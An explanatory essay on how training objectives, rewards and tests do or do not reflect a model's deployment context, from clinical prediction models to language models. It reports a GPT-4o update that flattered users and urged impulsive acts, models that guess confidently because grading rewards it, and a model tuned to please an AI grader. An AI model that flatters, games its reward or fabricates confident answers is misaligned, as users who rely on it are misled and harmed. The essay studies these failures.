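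The FDA uses a related term, "context of use", in draft guidance from January 2025 on AI that supports decisions about drugs. The term means a model's role and scope in answering a particular question. Under the guidance, a model's risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. One example is a model that predicts which people in a drug trial can safely go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The risk is high if nothing else informs that decision, because someone sent home by mistake could have a life-threatening reaction.

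None of these rules explicitly requires developers to justify their choice of loss function. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the reasons for key design choices and why the performance metrics are appropriate. A regulator could read this as a requirement to justify the training objective, but a provider might try to satisfy it by naming cross-entropy and reporting AUC.

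Even a plain description of what a model predicts could be useful. If a hospital had read that the first sepsis model predicted billed cases of sepsis at the moment clinicians intervened, it might have noticed that this didn't match the model's purpose.

### Do assessments change models?

The eye-screening study is good evidence that looking at deployment context can change how people use a system. The researchers saw patients making unnecessary journeys and amended the procedure during the study. There is less evidence that the study changed the model. In India, the system still rejected many more images than experts did, although differences in patients and cameras make it hard to compare this result directly with Thailand's.

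Epic changed the sepsis model itself. Wong and colleagues write that the second version addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods, but Epic might have made some of these changes without outside criticism. The new version was also slow to reach patients, since many organisations were still using the first version four years after the 2021 study. In both cases, the most revealing tests were done after the systems were in clinical use.

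Evidence about formal impact assessments is weaker. Holmes and colleagues cite real examples suggesting that organisations can lack the expertise to do them well, and reviews that found AI documentation was often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. These findings suggest that some assessments produce documents of little use, but they don't show how often a good assessment leads a team to choose a different target, loss or threshold. To find out, researchers could compare a model's design before and after an assessment and record which changes resulted from it.

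An assessment is more likely to matter if someone has the authority to act on it. Many of the ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues lacked that authority. A hospital could, for example, refuse to switch on a sepsis model until a silent trial shows that the model finds enough patients before their doctors do. The developer would then have a commercial reason to train the model on a target that matches this use.

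## What changes when one model serves many uses?

The developers of Epic's sepsis model knew what it was for, even if they chose a poor target. A large language model, which writes text in response to instructions, is general-purpose, meaning that its developers build it without one fixed use in mind. They can't know whether someone will use it to draft a poem, check a contract or ask about a drug dose, so nobody can draw up a complete cost matrix for its errors before training.

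### Predicting the next token

Training begins with pretraining. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which may become D, EEP, SEE and K. The model reads a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text supplies the label, which is the token that actually came next, and the loss is cross-entropy. Pretraining is therefore ordinary classification with a very large number of classes.

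As with classifiers, the loss depends only on the probability given to the recorded answer. If a leaflet says "take 5 mg", the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability went to "five", which is also correct, or to "50", which would be an overdose. The loss is averaged over all the tokens regardless of how much each one matters to a reader, so a badly predicted comma can add as much to it as a badly predicted dose.

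Developers often report this loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, the same as if the model were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time.

When developers have no specific use in mind, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities is a sensible choice, for the same reasons as with classifiers. But a language model's probabilities describe what people write, which can differ from what is true or useful. If many people repeat a misconception, a model that predicts their text well will repeat it too.

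### Later training adds other objectives

OpenAI described its later training stages in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first trains a pretrained model to imitate good responses written by people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. Some tasks can be checked automatically, such as by running a program to see whether it works.

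These stages greatly affect what a model can do, which became an issue in a debate about limiting AI progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's argument for using perplexity, or equivalently cross-entropy, to compare developers' models.

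Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which called the loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had both a lower loss and a lower score than o3 (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

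A few pairs of models are weak evidence, but a broader estimate agrees with them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov isn't sure this applies to the leading companies' private models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure.

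A useful model can also have a high loss. Larsen and colleagues observe that a very capable model could never use the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to words like "zero", so its loss on ordinary text would be very high, but most users could work around the gap.

Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring success, so it has to get thousands of small objectives right instead of one. It has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

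The later stages give developers several chances to take a use into account. The company that builds a product on the model, called the deployer here, has others. It can write system instructions, which the model receives before each conversation, and it can run its own tests. For a pharmacy's chatbot, the choices might look like this:

| Where context can enter | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
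| Training tasks | Model developer | Include questions from patients as well as from medical exams |
| Raters | Model developer | Ask pharmacists to judge answers about doses |
| Reward | Model developer | Penalise a wrong dose more than a wrong film title |
| System instructions | Deployer | Tell the model to refer unclear dose questions to staff |
| Tests before release | Deployer | Use questions that customers have really asked |

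### A reward signal that favoured flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

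Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the main reward signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.55. If they make up 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. By setting the weights, the developer decides how much honesty to trade for approval, even if nobody has discussed that trade.

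OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for different reasons:

| Test | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements didn't capture sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy |

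The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because trial users had responded well. But such trials used thumbs-up ratings among other measures, and the new reward signal also included them. If people reward flattery, a trial that counts their ratings is a poor check on a model trained on such ratings.

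The company saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, hallucination or flaws in personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial had gone well. Other planned changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

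OpenAI wrote this early assessment itself, within about a week. The update combined several changes, so the assessment can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It is stronger evidence about the tests, because OpenAI had good reason not to publicize that it had overruled its experts.

The account also reports that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus for OpenAI. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a title for a poem. Part of a general-purpose model's deployment context may not exist until after release.

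Reward signals can also come from other AI models, which can introduce their own errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making the new models "nice to work with".

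### When does guessing pay?

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They trace the problem partly to pretraining. After the words "her birthday is", a text nearly always continues with a date. If the training text gives no clue about which date, the model gets the lowest expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates. When it has to write one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would predict text badly.

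Kalai and colleagues prove a more general link between writing falsehoods and failing to recognise them. They consider a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods. The model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of possible falsehoods. If the model is calibrated in the sense their theorem requires, and falsehoods greatly outnumber true answers, the share of its written statements that are false is at least about twice its error rate on this test.

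For an unknown birthday, 364 dates are false. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. Doubling that test error rate gives 1, which is very close to the real error rate of 364/365.

By the theory's rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This applies only to models that fit the text well. Developers can later train a model to admit ignorance, so there must be another reason why models keep guessing.

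Kalai and colleagues find that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined graded answers this way.

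A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A penalty of t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. Elkan's rule gives the same threshold if the penalty is k for a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a correct one.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious one says "I don't know" to the other 40, while the guesser answers them all and gets four right:

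| Confidence needed | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model's score | Guesser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Under ordinary grading, the guesser scores higher despite making 36 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and stating the required confidence in each question. A model could then learn to guess in a quiz but decline to answer when a question requires 90% confidence and the model is less sure. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The confidence thresholds in a general test could even be random. The test would measure whether a model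 can follow a given threshold, and each deployer would still have to choose the right one.

The argument proves that guessing raises scores under right-or-wrong grading, but not that models guess for this reason, since developers also train on other signals. Those signals may also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if a reward favours confident, detailed answers over accurate ones, training will lead to more detailed fabrications.

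### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the set in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm published rates for OpenAI's new models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and lists the lowest rates on its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The "effort" setting controls how much work a model does before answering.

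| Model, autumn 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% |
| LFM3-1.7B, a small model | 8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |

If a model answered 75% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 59%, about 15% of its responses would be false, not 59%. A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

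Right-or-wrong grading alone can't explain rates as different as 4% and 59%, because leading developers are judged on many of the same public tests. Their own choices in later training probably matter, but the figures don't show which ones. Models have also become more knowledgeable. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when Artificial Analysis launched the test, only three models were more likely to answer correctly than to hallucinate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% of the questions correctly.

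Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score, 67. This score falls as wrong answers increase and is zero when there are as many wrong answers as correct ones. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Each wrong answer would then carry a penalty of 1, which suits someone who wants any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

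An imaginary model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4% is wrong on only 1.6% of questions. At a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it scores about 58, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher. At a penalty of 9, the imaginary model scores about 46 and Claude Fable 5.2 about −29. A quiz company and a pharmacy could therefore read the same results and reasonably choose different models. Artificial Analysis advises choosing a model according to the demands of the use case when knowledge is important.

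Some newer tests are closer to a particular job. The firm's version of a legal test by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A document that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, so adding even one doubtful claim is risky. A law firm can learn more from this test than from a general quiz, though it still has to check whether its own work resembles the tasks.

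### Testing a product built on someone else's model

Deployers rarely find a public test that fits their product. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* between February and May 2025 mostly built products on existing models they couldn't retrain. One worked on software that summarises speech in healthcare, where one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a clinical report. Some used public rankings to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a comprehensive set of standard tests on their product. One called such tests "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

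They relied mainly on people. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 12 began with "vibe checks", trying the system informally to get a feel for it. Thirteen also used automated tests. The developer of a writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters and scored each response out of ten in a spreadsheet, but the scores still depended on whether a line felt right.

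Simple ratings were often too crude. A participant who worked on legal research said a thumbs-down couldn't show which of several specific failures had occurred. Watching users was more informative. When one team asked users to think aloud, the technical staff considered it a bug that a response only roughly matched the request, but the user was delighted with it.

Finding a fault was easier than fixing it. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements, which is the gap the paper's title refers to. One tester found a chatbot patronising, but the team couldn't tell from this whether to change its tone, persona, answer length or the order of the conversation. Many products also search documents and pass the results to the model, so a bad answer may come from the search, the instructions, the model or some combination. A developer of a special-purpose classifier can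 have similar trouble, but can at least retrain the classifier.

Another company measured "groundedness", meaning whether the company's documents supported an answer. Its staff chose this measure partly because colleagues objected to it least. They had never decided what result would be unacceptable, and when a participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

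One participant had a more useful method, borrowed from safety engineering. The team listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements and linked each test to a requirement. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product didn't meet, but might still have to find the cause.

The paper argues that informal checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams make these checks more systematic rather than replace them. The GPT-4o case partly supports this, because the experts' vague unease was the best warning OpenAI had. But the company overruled that warning, partly because nobody had turned it into a test. The interviews also can't show whether teams that relied on such checks built better products, and participants were describing the models of early 2025.

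### Does general training save work or move it?

General training saves deployers a lot of work. A pharmacy that wants a chatbot can describe the job in ordinary language instead of collecting thousands of labelled conversations and training a model. If it later decides that wrong answers are more harmful than it had thought, it can edit a sentence in that description to ask for 95% confidence instead of 90%. This resembles training a classifier with cross-entropy and weighing the harm of each type of error afterwards, which worked well when the model was flexible and its probabilities were reliable.

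It is less certain that a general-purpose model would give the pharmacy reliable probabilities. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. They also say that existing models may or may not adjust their answers properly to a stated confidence threshold. The pharmacy would have to test this itself.

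The pharmacy could take 200 real questions with known answers and instruct the chatbot to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. Suppose the chatbot answers 100 of them and gets 95 right. If each right answer earns 1 point, each wrong answer loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0, its total is 95 − 45 = 50. If it gets only 85 right, its total is 85 − 135 = −50, which is worse than saying "I don't know" to every customer. The pharmacy couldn't tell from a high rank on a general test which of these results to expect.

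The pharmacy also has to find out whether 9 is the right penalty, which is as hard as it was for the classifiers. General training moves this work from the developer to the deployer. There is a good argument for that, because the pharmacy can talk to its customers and staff, while the developer may not know the pharmacy exists. But the pharmacy can't change the rewards that shaped the model, and the interviews suggest that many deployers lack a reliable way to test the models they have bought.

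The developer also keeps some responsibility, because one choice of reward affects every product that uses the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when GPT-4o became sycophantic, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. A deployer can add instructions against flattery, but only after noticing it, and an update may change the model's behaviour again. Developers could help by publishing how often a model is wrong at different levels of stated confidence, and by telling deployers when its rewards change.

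If a model does badly in a deployer's tests, the deployer can rewrite the model's instructions, have a person check the risky answers, or switch suppliers. The speech-training company switched when Google's transcripts began leaving out "um". If none of these options is enough, the deployer needs a model trained for its own purpose.
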